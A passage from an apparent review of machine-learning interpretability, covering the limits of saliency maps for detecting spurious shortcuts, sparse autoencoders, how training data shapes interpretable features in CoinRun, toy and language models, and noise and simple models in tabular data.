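| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Background shortcut | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Mislabelled training images | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The participants rejected the model trained on mislabelled images most firmly, but they did so because of its wrong predictions and mostly ignored the maps. When the model relied on the background shortcut, most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. People can recognise dogs without help, so participants might rely more on maps in a task where they cannot judge the predictions themselves.

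### Shortcuts that the user does not know about

In the 2020 study, the researchers knew that the fault was in the background. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the case where the user does not know where to look. They used knee X-rays, photographs of dogs, and hand X-rays from which a network estimates the patient's stage of bone development. In each dataset they gave one class an artificial signal, either a small hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background.

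To confirm that a network had learned the signal, they added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85 percent of the predictions switched to the class with the signal, they counted the network as faulty. They counted a network as healthy only if fewer than 10 percent switched, for every class and every signal.

The maps did highlight the tag when the image contained one, but maps for healthy networks often highlighted it too. The table gives the SSIM between each method's maps of tagged images and an ideal map that marks only the tag.

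| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty network | Hand X-rays, healthy network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, healthy network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, plain gradients marked the tag slightly more clearly in the network that ignored it. A tag has sharp, high-contrast edges, so the outline effect from the 2018 tests may partly explain this. The gap between networks was wider on the hand X-rays, but a developer with only one network cannot make that comparison. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and the methods did not reliably reveal it even when the researchers knew it was there.

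The team also compared faulty and healthy networks on images without the signal, the kind a developer who does not suspect a tag would use. In the tag experiments, the similarity between the two networks' maps was between 0.32 and 0.42 for gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb. A developer could not conclude from this difference that a tag is to blame, and maps can also differ between two healthy networks, just as feature rankings for tabular data can change from one training run to the next.

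The stronger evidence comes from a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and left the other group uninformed. Participants saw the model's predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation:

- SmoothGrad maps.
- The training images that most influenced the prediction, ranked with influence functions.
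- TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, such as X-rays with a tag.

On the same five-point scale, participants who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a median rating of 4, whether or not they had been warned. SmoothGrad and the influential images each lowered the median to 3 in both groups. With TCAV, the median was 3 for participants who had not been warned and 2 for those who had. Participants rejected the faulty model only when they had both TCAV and a warning.

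### Confirming a fault and discovering one

These results make sense given the difference between confirming a suspected fault and discovering an unknown one. A developer who suspects the hospital tag can collect X-rays with tags, compute maps for the class in which tags are common and see whether the tag stands out. TCAV requires even more prior knowledge, because the user must supply examples of the suspected concept. Influence functions require a test image that contains the signal. All of these checks, like the groups in Waterbirds, depend on someone having already identified the shortcut.

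A developer who already suspects a particular signal, however, can test for it more directly. Adebayo and colleagues verified their faulty networks by adding the tag and counting how many predictions changed, without using any explanation. This measures the tag's effect, which a saliency map only suggests. Saliency maps are therefore most reliable for faults that a developer could check without them. They can still help when the suspected signal is difficult to add or remove, such as the general look of images from one hospital's scanner.

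Discovering shortcuts matters more in practice, because validation and test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out. A saliency map could make a developer suspicious, but only if the shortcut is visible, appears in the images the developer inspects and looks out of place to them.

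### Cleaner maps from adversarially trained networks

Saliency maps also depend on how a network was trained. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, cite several earlier studies in which adversarially trained networks had much cleaner maps than ordinary ones. They propose that ordinary networks have noisier maps because they do not filter out weakly relevant features. Most networks use units that output zero when their input is negative and pass positive inputs unchanged. An irrelevant feature that produces positive inputs at every layer therefore reaches the output, and its pixels receive a gradient. Switching off internal activity belonging to the background changed the networks' decisions much less than switching off activity belonging to the object, yet the networks appeared to pass both kinds of activity forward about equally often.

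A linear model shows why adversarial training would remove such features. Suppose one pixel differs between the classes by 0.5 in the helpful direction and 1,000 others by 0.01 each, all with a weight of 1. Together the weak pixels add 10 to the score for the correct class, so an ordinary model gains a lot from them. If an attacker can shift every pixel by 0.03, each weak pixel contributes $0.01 - 0.03 = -0.02$ in the worst case, and together they subtract 20. The strong pixel still adds 0.47. Adversarial training therefore pushes the weights of the 1,000 weak pixels towards zero. Because a linear model's map consists of its weights, those pixels fade from the map, leaving only the strong one.

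Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured a related effect with formal explanations. A formal explanation is a set of pixels with a mathematical guarantee that, as long as they keep their values, changing the others by up to 5 percent each cannot alter the prediction. To find the set, the algorithm ranks the pixels by how much they could affect the prediction. Starting with the least sensitive, it tests whether each pixel can vary within the 5 percent limit, along with those that have already passed, without altering the prediction. A verifier, a program that proves properties of networks, runs each test. If it cannot rule out a changed prediction, the pixel becomes part of the explanation.

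On MNIST images that the networks classified correctly, the average explanation contained 177 of the 784 pixels for an ordinary network and 128 for an adversarially trained one, or 28 percent fewer. The adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate, at 92.9 percent compared with 93.8. Explanations of misclassified images were much larger, with 399 pixels for the ordinary network and 311 for the adversarially trained one. Wu and colleagues suggest that adversarial training teaches a network which pixels carry the key information, so it needs fewer of them.

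These averages exclude images for which no allowed change to the pixels can alter the network's answer. These images made up 4 percent of correctly classified images for the ordinary network and 52.3 percent for the robust one. Their explanations contain no pixels, so counting them as zero would lower the averages to about 170 and 61 pixels. The 28 percent figure therefore understates the overall difference.

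But the size of a formal explanation is itself a measure of robustness. A network that resists small changes needs fewer fixed pixels by definition, whether or not it uses sensible features. A network that answers "3" to every image, for example, needs no fixed pixels, so its explanations are all empty. The result is therefore weak evidence that robust networks are easier for people to understand, and Wu and his co-authors leave the question of whether the explanations are useful to people for future work.

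### Is a cleaner map more faithful?

A noisy saliency map can be faithful if the network does respond to scattered pixels. Kim and colleagues tried to rule this out by replacing the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 by 10 patch of random pixels. The patch contains no information about the label, and test accuracy barely changed. The saliency maps still marked pixels inside the patch, which the researchers took as proof that maps can be unfaithful.

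That conclusion goes too far if faithfulness means reflecting what the model computes. A nonzero gradient means that changing the patch slightly would change the score. The network may have used the random pixels to memorise particular training images, or may never have learned to ignore them. In either case, the map correctly shows that the network is sensitive to useless pixels, and the flaw is in the network. The experiment does show that a map can highlight regions that are irrelevant to the task.

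Adversarial training changes the network, but the gradient still describes exactly how the score responds to tiny changes in the input. The cleaner map is therefore no more faithful than before, but it describes a network whose behaviour is easier to follow. It does not explain the ordinary network, which may be the one a developer is using. Changing the explanation method can make a map cleaner but less faithful. Guided backpropagation produces sharper maps of the same network by discarding part of the gradient, and it did badly in the randomisation tests. A clean map is useful evidence only if the developer knows whether the training or the explanation method made it clean.

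### Searching text for unknown faults

Some newer methods search for faults directly, without relying on a person to notice something odd in a picture, and the main tests of these methods use text. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features, to language models processing 113 labelled datasets. In CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one feature was active on many ungrammatical sentences labelled "grammatical". The majority vote of three language models differed from 25 percent of the labels in a sample of 1,000. In another dataset, a punctuation feature separated human writing from AI writing, because the AI texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones more often ended in a space.

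The team then found that logistic regression, a much simpler method, could reveal both faults, and they conclude that the autoencoders offered no clear advantage. But they ran this comparison after learning from the autoencoder what to look for, so it is better evidence that logistic regression can confirm these faults than that anyone would have discovered them with it.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested discovery more directly. They passed each text through a language model and recorded which of an autoencoder's 65,536 features were active. They then looked for pairs of features that occur together unusually often, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

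$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

$p(i)$ is the share of texts with feature $i$, and $p(i,j)$ is the share with both features. The result is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that always occur together. If 12 of 1,000 texts are in Croatian, 15 are full of emojis and 10 are both, the value is 0.87. Features with similar meanings, such as "dog" and "pet", also score highly, so the method keeps only pairs whose descriptions differ in meaning.

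The team planted ten texts with an artificial correlation, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder method recovered the correlations. A language model given the same texts found the correlations only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

The method also found a flaw that nobody had introduced deliberately. In 10,000 training examples for Tulu 3, an openly documented language model, mathematical prompts correlated with the word "hope" in the answers. The cause was the sentence "I hope it is correct", which the dataset's creators had requested as a formatting device. Tests on new prompts showed that Tulu 3 had learned to add the sentence to its answers to multi-part problems involving a character, sometimes even when the problem was about programming. The language model used for comparison had missed this correlation. A person still has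 to sift the results, because 65,536 features form about 2 billion pairs.

Sparse autoencoders have not passed sanity checks as clearly. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) adapted the 2018 parameter test and found that features from a random network can score almost as high for interpretability as those from a trained one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze parts of the autoencoder itself at random values and found that interpretability fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. On artificial data with 3,200 known features of widely varying frequency, three of the four designs they tested recovered 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them among the most common.

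An autoencoder could therefore miss a fault that involves a rare feature. The results of Jiang et al. are consistent with this, because Croatian and emojis can each be common enough in an autoencoder's own training data for it to learn them, even if the combination is rare. Jiang et al. also check their findings against the texts and the model's behaviour, so they rely less on interpretability scores.

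*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to write possible shortcuts as short computer programs, such as a rule that is true if a sentence contains "never". It keeps only the rules that predict a label in statistical tests on two separate parts of the data. A second language model then edits the pattern out of a sentence while preserving the meaning, and the system measures how far the classifier's prediction moves. This tests whether the classifier uses the pattern, since a correlation in the data does not always become a shortcut in the model. On MultiNLI, the test confirmed nine of ten candidate shortcuts in BERT but only six in RoBERTa, which did not rely on the patterns that BERT associated with contradiction.

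The rules can also replace hand-made group labels for retraining a model's last layer. On a set of online comments, they gave 70.1 percent worst-group accuracy, the same as human labels. But the shortcuts in MultiNLI were already well known, and the language model may have seen descriptions of them in its training data, so finding them is weak evidence that the method can discover unknown shortcuts. Rules about words also cannot describe shortcuts in images, such as a blurred background in an X-ray.

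## Training-set size and interpretable features in CoinRun and toy networks

Training data can also determine whether a network has interpretable features at all. The most direct evidence comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the end of each level. A program randomly generates the levels from a fixed set of objects, so researchers can control exactly how many different levels a network trains on.

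In 2020 researchers trained a network to play CoinRun by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its parameters to earn more reward. Only collecting the coin earned a reward. The network received one image of 64 by 64 pixels at a time and had no memory. It output a probability for each action and a value, which estimates the chance of completing the level, reduced slightly the longer it would take to reach the coin.

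### Object detectors in a CoinRun network

The team studied the third of the network's five convolutional layers. Such a layer has a set of channels, each of which records where in the image a certain pattern occurs. Integrated gradients, the method that scores pixels for saliency maps, can also score the activity of a hidden layer. If $a$ is the layer's activity and $F$ is the rest of the network, which computes the value from $a$, the scores are

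$$a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The scores add up to $F(a) - F(0)$, so they divide the layer's total effect on the value among its channels and positions. The team then summarised the channels as a few recurring patterns, or features, and looked at the game images that activated each one most. Some features responded to coins, others to buzzsaws or to enemies moving left.

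The features helped explain individual errors. In one frame, the value rose from 95 to 98 percent because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another, it fell from 94 to 85 percent, mainly because the network mistook its own crouching character for a buzzsaw.

To check that the network used these features, the team edited its weights. Each feature corresponds to a direction $v$ in the layer's activity. Multiplying the next layer's weights by

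$$P = I - \frac{v v^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

makes that layer ignore any activity along $v$ and leaves its response to everything else unchanged. The original network lost 0.37 percent of 10,000 test levels to buzzsaws. After the team removed the buzzsaw feature, it lost 12.76 percent to buzzsaws and no more than before to other causes. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies raised losses to those enemies from 0.16 to 4.69 percent. Losses to right-moving enemies also rose, from 0.12 to 0.97 percent, perhaps because enemies can turn around.

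This is stronger evidence than a saliency map, since the edits had the effects expected from the features' labels. But when the team made the buzzsaws invisible, the original network failed 32.20 percent of levels because of them. The edited network could therefore still detect many buzzsaws by some other means, and the features explain only part of its behavior.

### From 100 training levels to 100,000

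The team then trained two networks at each of seven training-set sizes. All 14 completed more than 99 percent of the levels they had trained on. Two researchers rated eight features in each network without being told how many levels it had trained on. They judged whether a feature responded consistently to the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense. A background object, for example, should have no effect. Each cell of the table gives the figures for the two networks.

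| Training levels | Unseen levels completed (%) | Features interpretable, researcher 1 (%) | Features interpretable, researcher 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.8, 64.1 | 52.5, 15.0 | 8.8, 3.8 |
| 300 | 67.0, 67.6 | 22.5, 13.8 | 8.8, 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 74.9, 73.5 | 11.3, 15.0 | 10.0, 21.3 |
| 3,000 | 89.9, 90.4 | 45.0, 23.8 | 26.3, 45.0 |
| 10,000 | 97.5, 97.4 | 90.0, 53.8 | 56.3, 72.5 |
| 30,000 | 98.7, 98.9 | 75.0, 90.0 | 90.0, 83.8 |
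| 100,000 | 99.3, 99.4 | 91.3, 96.3 | 70.0, 77.5 |

The average of the four ratings rises from 20 percent at 100 training levels to 84 percent at 100,000. Most of the increase comes between 1,000 and 30,000 levels, at somewhat larger training sets than the improvement in play. Networks trained on 3,000 levels completed nine in ten unseen levels, but the researchers rated only about a third of these networks' features as interpretable.

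A network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how much time was left in each one. Its value estimate rose smoothly towards the end of the level, and the features behind that estimate responded to irrelevant background objects.

The ratings are noisy, with the two researchers giving the same 100-level network 52.5 and 8.8 percent. The team called the scoring subjective and listed two further flaws. The raters were not completely blind, because a smooth value curve suggests that the network trained on few levels. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which could bias the result towards that trend. The team therefore described the figures as mainly illustrative. The trend is still hard to dismiss as noise, since all 12 ratings for networks trained on 10,000 or more levels are higher than any of the 16 ratings for the others.

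### The diversity hypothesis

The team's diversity hypothesis was that diverse training data are necessary, and usually sufficient, for a network to develop interpretable features, as long as the data vary at the same level of abstraction as the features. Without diversity, a network can succeed by memorising, so training does not push it towards general features, and people can only interpret features that are fairly general. Diverse data will not produce a feature that is useless for the task, but the team expected diversity to be enough in most cases, because a lack of it is usually what prevents a network from generalising.

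The phrase "level of abstraction" comes from a difference between the network's layers. The team found clear features almost only in the layer that detects objects. Earlier layers seemed to have memorised particular colour combinations, and later layers mixed objects together in ways that were hard to interpret. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but uses only a small set of pictures and a few simple rules.

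Another experiment complicates the hypothesis. The team tried feature visualisation, which generates images meant to strongly activate a chosen feature, but got only clouds of colour. Retraining the network on a version of the game with randomly generated pictures of the objects did not help. The team suggested that a network may need only as much visual skill as its task demands, so diversity matters only if the task requires the network to handle it.

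The experiment also cannot separate the effects of diversity and quantity, because every additional level increases both. A better test would compare many similar levels with the same number of varied ones. The team considered the hypothesis highly unproven.

### More features than neurons

CoinRun networks are too complicated for researchers to see exactly how they store a memorised level, but toy networks can be small enough to draw on a page. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) used toy networks to study superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

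Their main model compresses a list of $n$ features, $x$, into $m$ hidden values, $h$, and tries to reconstruct the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W$ is the direction in which the network stores one feature, and $b$ is a list of constants learned in training. With five features and two hidden values, a network trained on features that are usually active stores the two most important at right angles and does not store the other three. If the features are rarely active, it stores all five, in directions that point to the corners of a pentagon.

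A pentagon with corners at distance 1 from the centre shows why this works. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, then $W^\top h$ is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Setting every entry of $b$ to −0.31 reduces the neighbours to zero, and ReLU removes the negative values. The network then correctly outputs only the first feature, though with a value of 0.69 instead of 1. If the first and third features are active together, the output is zero for both and 0.31 for the second, which is inactive. Superposition therefore works only when features rarely occur together.

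Superposition may explain why many neurons in real networks respond to several unrelated things. Each of the two hidden values in the pentagon carries information about several features, so neither has a single meaning. Under superposition, an interpretable feature is a direction that combines several neurons, and researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover these directions.

### Stored examples and general features

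Elhage and colleagues generated unlimited training data. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on datasets of limited size. Each example had 10,000 possible features, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being active, so about ten were active on average. They scaled every example to the same length and compressed it into two hidden values.

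With a small dataset, the feature directions were scattered irregularly, but the hidden values of the training examples formed a regular polygon, with one example at each corner. The network had stored each example as if it were a feature. With a large dataset, the network instead stored five of the 10,000 true features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest.

To follow the change, the team measured how much of the hidden space each training example has to itself:

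$$D_i = \frac{\lVert h_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat h_i \cdot h_j)^2}$$

Here $h_i$ is the example's pair of hidden values and $\hat h_i$ is that pair scaled to length 1. If $T$ examples form a regular polygon, each has $2/T$ of a dimension, or 0.2 each for ten examples. The measured values followed this rule for small datasets but not for larger ones. A similar measure for the true features stayed near zero until the dataset was large, then rose sharply for five of them.

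Between these two regimes, the error on new examples rose to a peak before it fell. Researchers call this pattern, in which more data makes a network worse over some range, double descent. It appeared even though the data had no wrong labels, and it also occurred in networks with more hidden values.

Two outside researchers repeated the work. Adam Jermyn found the same regimes, but general features appeared only at about 20,000 examples, compared with 5,000 in the original, and neither he nor the original researchers could explain the difference. Marius Hobbhahn used a tenth as many features and made each ten times as likely to be active. He also found double descent, but with about a tenth as many examples.

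Jermyn also asked what determines the training-set size at which general features appear. Changing the penalty on large weights did not affect this size, but changing how often features occurred did. Networks with two hidden values learned general features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training data. Hobbhahn's result fits this rule, because his features reached ten appearances with a tenth of the data. The pattern was less clear in networks with more hidden values.

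A follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), a set of informal research notes, revised part of this account. The hard-to-interpret networks between the two regimes resulted from poor optimisation. When the researchers tried a range of learning rates (the size of the training steps), they found that memorising gave the lowest training error up to about 500,000 examples, and general features gave the lowest error beyond that.

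The form of memorisation changed as the dataset grew. Only about one in a hundred pairs of examples shares an active feature, so a network can store most examples separately in a dataset of under 1,000. Larger datasets have more overlaps, and the best memorising networks stored clusters of examples with shared features, which are partway between single examples and general features.

In a dataset of 500,000 examples, each feature appears about 500 times. The networks in the original study learned general features from much smaller datasets, although memorising would have fitted their training data better. The amount of data needed for interpretable features therefore depends on the training process as well as the data, and the figure of ten appearances is unlikely to apply to other networks.

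### Repeated text and the copying circuits of language models

Jermyn also repeated one example several times in a dataset that was otherwise large enough for the network to learn general features. When one of 30,000 examples appeared five times, the network stored that example and four general features, leaving out a fifth general feature. Language models' training data is similar because web text contains many duplicates.

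Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained language models on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 90 percent appeared only once. The rest repeated a small sample. When the sample was 0.1 percent of the data and appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as a model half its size. Repeating a larger sample a few times, or a tiny one very many times, reduced performance much less.

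Hernandez and colleagues offer a rough calculation to explain this. The larger model has an average loss of about 2.0 per token, and a model half its size has a loss of about 2.2. If memorising the repeated tenth of the data uses up half of the larger model's capacity, its average loss becomes

$$0.9 \times 2.2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.98$$

which is slightly below 2.0. Training therefore favours memorisation, although it makes the model worse on all other text. A model cannot memorise a large sample that it sees only a few times, and a tiny sample takes up little capacity, which would explain why the damage peaks in between.

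The team then examined induction heads, one of the better-understood circuits in language models. An attention head is a component that uses information from earlier tokens. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same token will follow it again. If a text has already mentioned "Dursley", they help the model complete the name after "Durs". They work on any text, including random sequences, so they cannot consist of memorised passages.

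When 3 percent of the training data was repeated at the most harmful rate, general performance fell by no more than if the model had lost 15 percent of its parameters. A measure of how well attention heads find the earlier token fell by as much, on average, as if the model had lost 32 percent of its parameters. When copying the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, some models did only as well as ordinary models a third their size. The last three times the name "Potters" appeared, a small model trained on unique text gave the correct ending a probability above 97 percent, while the same kind of model trained with repeats gave it less than 4 percent.

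These models trained on equal amounts of text, so the damage came from repetition rather than from having less data. The result shows that a general, well-understood circuit becomes weaker, but not that memorising models are harder to interpret. The mechanism is also not fully clear. In one two-layer model, a simpler copying head seemed to have replaced the induction head, but the team could not determine whether induction heads were less active or other heads were interfering with them.

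### One million photographs or 400 million

More varied data does not always give clearer features. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found that vision models trained on huge web datasets are not the easiest to interpret. They tested 767 individual units (mostly channels) from nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people.

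Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. Someone who understood the unit would choose correctly. With natural photographs as the examples, people chose correctly about 80 percent of the time for every model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, which was nearly ten years old. In each of two pairs of models with the same design, one was trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and the other, a CLIP model, on 400 million web images. The larger datasets gave no overall improvement.

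Even the 80 percent score overstates how well people understood the units, because the two photographs were the ones that activated each unit most and least in all of ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme photographs for two of the models, the scores fell sharply, which showed that people understood what activated a unit most strongly but not how it behaved in general.

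CLIP models were a partial exception. Their later layers were clearly more interpretable than their early ones, while models with the same architectures trained on ImageNet showed a much weaker trend. More data may change which parts of a network are interpretable without changing the average. But CLIP also trains on captions, so the amount of data may not be the cause.

Superposition may partly explain why this result differs from the one in CoinRun. Zimmermann and colleagues assumed that each unit stands for one feature, so their test would miss clear features that are spread over many units. But most of the CoinRun features consisted largely of a single channel, so superposition cannot be the whole explanation.

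The difference in the range of data probably matters more. The CoinRun networks with few interpretable features had trained on 3,000 levels or fewer, and those trained on 1,000 or fewer failed on at least a quarter of new levels. ImageNet models generalise well to new photographs of the same kind, so they may already be past the stage at which more data helps. The CoinRun ratings also stopped rising, averaging 85 percent at 30,000 levels and 84 percent at 100,000. On this reading, a network needs enough diversity to stop memorising, and data beyond that point improves interpretability little. Nobody has tested this by training the vision models on much smaller sets and repeating the study.

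### How often a concept must appear

The training data affect which concepts have a feature, even though more data may not make the average unit clearer. One indication comes from sparse autoencoders trained on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had room for 34 million features and used about 12 million. Claude could name every London borough, but researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them. Chemical elements that appeared often in the training text nearly always had a feature, while those that appeared rarely usually did not.

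The same pattern held for cities, animals and foods. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features in use. With 12 million features, that is a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. At this rate, finding a separate feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion features.

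This makes sense because an autoencoder with limited capacity reduces its error most by covering common concepts. The model may still represent a concept that has no feature of its own by combining other features, such as "in New York state" and "large city that is not a capital". The Sonnet result also leaves open whether the autoencoders' training data or the model's matters, because both were trained on very similar text.

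Making the autoencoder larger has drawbacks too. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoder features from CLIP and DINOv2 with attributes that people had labelled in images, such as a striped belly on a bird. Larger autoencoders had features that matched the labels more closely, but those features tended to respond less reliably when two images differed only in one attribute. Medium-sized autoencoders gave the best balance between matching the labels and responding reliably.

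Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, avoided the uncertainty about whose data matter by studying language models without an autoencoder. They asked when a model's recall of a fact follows a simple rule. If $s$ is the model's internal activity for "Miles Davis" and $o$ is its activity when it is about to answer "trumpet", a linear rule approximates the whole computation in between:

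$$o \approx Ws + b$$

The same $W$ and $b$ must work for other musicians and their instruments. The team tested each rule by using it to edit the activity for one subject so that the model gave another subject's answer. For OLMo, a family of models with public training data, they also counted how often the two names in each fact had appeared together at each stage of training.

The success of these edits correlated strongly (0.82) with the average count. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, a nearly perfect linear rule appeared once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times on average, whether early or late in training. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, a model of similar size, and about 4,000 for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo. With only three models, it is unclear how much of the difference is due to model size.

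A model can learn rare facts in a form that the linear rule does not capture, so this method of explanation can work poorly for them. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, yet the larger OLMo named the constellation correctly 84 percent of the time when given a few examples. Edits based on the linear rule worked only 44 percent of the time.

Interpretability can also reveal something about unknown training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a predictor on OLMo and used it to estimate how often various answers had appeared in GPT-J's training text. With measurements of the linear rules, 65 percent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 42 percent when the predictor used only the model's accuracy and confidence. Some errors were much larger. For example, the predictor estimated that the constellation Boötes had appeared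 974,550 times, but the true number was 2,817.

### How much data a sparse autoencoder needs

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on 5 million to 500 million tokens of activity from three language models. Autoencoders trained on the smaller sets often reconstructed the model's activity about as well as those trained on all the data. More data also did not consistently improve scores for how well a written description predicts when a feature is active.

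However, the individual features often differed. An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a model's activity into features, and a decoder, which turns the features back into activity. The team paired each feature with one from the 500-million-token autoencoder, once by comparing encoder directions and once by comparing decoder directions. They counted a strict match if both comparisons gave the same partner and both similarities were above 0.7, where 1 means identical directions. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and two autoencoder designs that limit the number of active features in different ways.

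| Design | Training tokens | Same partner both times (%) | Strict match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.15 | 28.42 |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.06 | 41.13 |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.28 | 47.26 |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.61 | 2.20 |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.15 | 16.94 |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.47 | 28.86 |

Having the same partner both times is, on its own, little evidence that two features have the same meaning. In one such pair, the feature from the smaller training set responded to medical words, and its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. An autoencoder can therefore do well on standard tests even though the meaning of many of its features depends on how much data it was trained on.

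The strict matches may even overstate how closely the autoencoders agree. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three published example pairs, both features have the same position among thousands, which would be very unlikely unless the autoencoders had started from the same random values. Different starting values can change the features even when the data stay the same. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite an overlap as low as 30 percent between standard autoencoders that differed only in their starting values. They show that better design choices can raise the average similarity of matched features to 0.80, and find that consistency also depends on how often a feature occurs.

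Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether a more diverse selection of data helps. They repeatedly added the example of the model's activity furthest from those already chosen, instead of choosing examples at random. In 79 percent of comparisons, this gave features that were easier to describe in words, but the autoencoders reconstructed the model's activity less well. The method also tended to select stronger activity, which averaged 29 percent above normal in the smallest selection for Gemma. The clearer descriptions may therefore come from this stronger activity rather than from diversity.

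## Noisy outcomes, simple models and unstable feature rankings in tabular data

There is no need to interpret a large network if a model small enough to read is just as accurate. Such models often exist for tabular data, where each row is a case, such as a loan applicant, and each column is a feature, such as income. Many outcomes that people predict from tables are noisy. For example, two borrowers may have identical records, but one repays and the other later loses a job and does not. Both labels are correct, but no model could have predicted both from the records.

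### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how well seven kinds of model predicted loan default from 23 features of a person's credit history. The data came from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. Test accuracy ranged from 69.7 to 73.8 percent and varied by about two points between test sets. An eight-layer neural network reached 72.2 percent, a decision tree with only seven leaves about 72 percent, and logistic regression, a simple linear method, 73.1 percent.

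The statistician Leo Breiman called this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film with four conflicting accounts of one murder. The Rashomon set contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best:

$$R(\mathcal{F},\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\ \hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is a class of models, such as all decision trees of a certain depth, and $\hat L(f)$ is the share of training examples that model $f$ gets wrong. The best model in the class is $\hat f$, and $\theta$ is the tolerance, such as one percentage point. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in the class that belong to the Rashomon set.

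Suppose a lender knows each borrower's answers to ten yes-or-no questions, and the answers are independent and evenly split. One question, whether the borrower has missed a payment, predicts default correctly 75 percent of the time, and the other nine carry no information. There are $10\times 4=40$ possible trees that ask one question and make a prediction for each answer. Only one is within a percentage point of the best accuracy, so the Rashomon ratio is 2.5 percent. If the tree asks another question on each branch, there are $10\times 9\times 9\times 16=12{,}960$ possible trees. Ninety of these make the same predictions as the best one-question tree, and the rest are at least 12.5 points less accurate. The larger class has more good trees but a lower ratio, 0.7 percent.

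### From noise to simpler models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue in four steps that noisy outcomes favour simple models.

1. Noise raises the variance of the loss. If a model errs on a share $e$ of examples and each label then flips with probability $q$, its new error is $e(1-q)+(1-e)q$. The loss on each example is 0 or 1, so its variance is the error times one minus the error. With $e=0.1$ and $q=0.2$, the error rises to 0.26 and the variance from 0.09 to 0.19.
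2. Higher variance makes generalisation worse, which means that accuracy on new examples falls further below accuracy on the training set.
3. The analyst notices this gap through cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, and switches to a simpler class of models.
4. The simpler class has a higher Rashomon ratio, so a larger share of its models are nearly optimal, and an even simpler model may be among them.

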